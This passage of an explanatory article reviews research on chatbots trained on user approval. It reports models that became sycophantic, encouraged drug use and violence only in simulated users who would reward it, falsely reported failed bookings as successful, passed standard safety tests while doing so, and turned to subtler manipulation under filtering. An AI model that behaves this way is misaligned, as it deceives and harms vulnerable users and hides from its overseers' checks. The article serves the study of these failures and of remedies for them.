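| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent gain is small in absolute terms because only about one reply in 1,000 got a heart before. The high weight added about 28 hearts per 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent with the low weight and 16 percent with the high one. These percentages mean little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, but the chatbot clearly became less helpful by this measure.

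Its tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye more often, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. In extreme cases, the version with the high weight said goodbye after every message while the user was still talking.

A cheerful false answer may be harder to notice than repeated goodbyes. The reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it offered little protection against a chatbot pleasing people with false answers. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened, so their experiment isn't direct evidence of sycophancy. It does show that users' approval can make a chatbot warmer and less helpful.

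The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely give hearts. The researchers used a safety classifier to remove such examples from its training data, but this helped only marginally. They relied on the separate safety reward instead, but the share of unsafe answers still rose slightly. Giving hearts less weight avoided most of the loss in helpfulness but none of the increase in unsafe answers.

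### Treating susceptible users differently

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a chatbot could learn to give harmful answers only to the simulated users who would reward them. In most of the experiments, one copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters played the user and rated the replies of another copy. The researchers trained the chatbot on its best- and worst-rated replies, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

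The experiments used four kinds of simulated conversation, in which users talked about personal problems such as drug use, asked whether to try something harmful, discussed politics, or tried to book travel with a tool that failed without their knowledge. In the first experiments, every user could be led to reward a harmful answer. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence and telling people that failed bookings had succeeded, even though the original version had already been trained for safety.

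In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only some of the users susceptible, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation came with some background on the user, and a susceptible user's background implied that he was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also do this when the background didn't suggest gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

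The other 98 percent of users honestly favoured good advice in their ratings, but this didn't protect the remaining 2 percent. A chatbot that encouraged everyone to take drugs would have lost most users' approval. It could please both groups by treating them differently, so the majority's ratings never counted against what it told the minority.

This behaviour is also hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which lack the cues that trigger the harmful replies. A random sample of real conversations might also contain few examples. If one conversation in 100 is about a serious personal problem and 2 percent of those users are susceptible, only one conversation in 5,000 will show the behaviour.

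Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the problem. First, they mixed existing safety data into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. The chatbot did better on the standard tests but remained almost as harmful in the conversations about personal problems. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safety data had worked.

They also had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. This often reduced the harm but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the travel conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, including one that penalised harmful replies instead of discarding them,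 but none worked best in every situation.

The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because the researchers had designed them to, so the study can't show how many real people would. Williams and colleagues call the simulation of users seeking advice unrealistic. But their main result requires only a small minority of users to be susceptible, and real people do seem to differ in how susceptible they are. In the 2025 experiment on conflicts, sycophantic replies did more to convince people with a favourable attitude towards AI that they were in the right. A commercial chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may also have the kind of background information that let the simulated chatbot tell users apart.

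### Paid raters and other remedies

Replacing users' ratings with paid judgements wouldn't remove the bias towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that people comparing replies tended to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training models on human evaluators' feedback led the models to mislead the evaluators about facts and code.

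An important advantage of using paid raters is that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply, so it can't learn to exploit that person's particular weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks if raters hold the conversations, because they then reveal information about themselves, as users do.

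Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage the harmful ones that Claude's users had tended to like. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 test conversations, each designed to lead a model to encourage a false belief or take over a personal decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model scored them. Choosing the highest-scoring reply neither increased nor reduced the harmful behaviour by much, so the reward model was better than users' ratings would suggest but offered no real protection.

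A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference, so the model would keep agreeing 20 percent of the time however strong the training was. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind keeps sycophancy from increasing while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. They didn't train a model with it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several replies.

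The penalty works only if the developer can tell which beliefs are false. This is feasible for trivia questions but much harder when a user claims that her sister is jealous of her. A penalty on all agreement would make the chatbot contradict people who are right.

Sycophancy doesn't appear to be getting steadily worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how much chatbots flattered and agreed with users, and found no substantial upward trend. This doesn't show how users' ratings affected any of the models, because developers may have countered the effect. An average can also hide severe cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which chatbots had reinforced people's delusions, and found that 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user.

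Conversations with the public can still help developers find sycophancy, even if the ratings encourage it. OpenAI's tests had missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, but the company recognised it within two days of the full release, while monitoring how people used the model. It cites this as a reason to learn from real use. But the A/B test had also involved real users, and OpenAI released the update because they approved of it. The company doesn't say which evidence changed its mind over the weekend.

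Developers could look for the problem earlier by having independent readers check a sample of the replies users liked most during an A/B test. Readers who saw the whole conversation, as OpenAI's contractors sometimes do, could judge whether the user had a false belief or was about to do something harmful, and whether the chatbot had encouraged it. To catch harm to a small group, the sample would need extra conversations about health, relationships and other personal problems.
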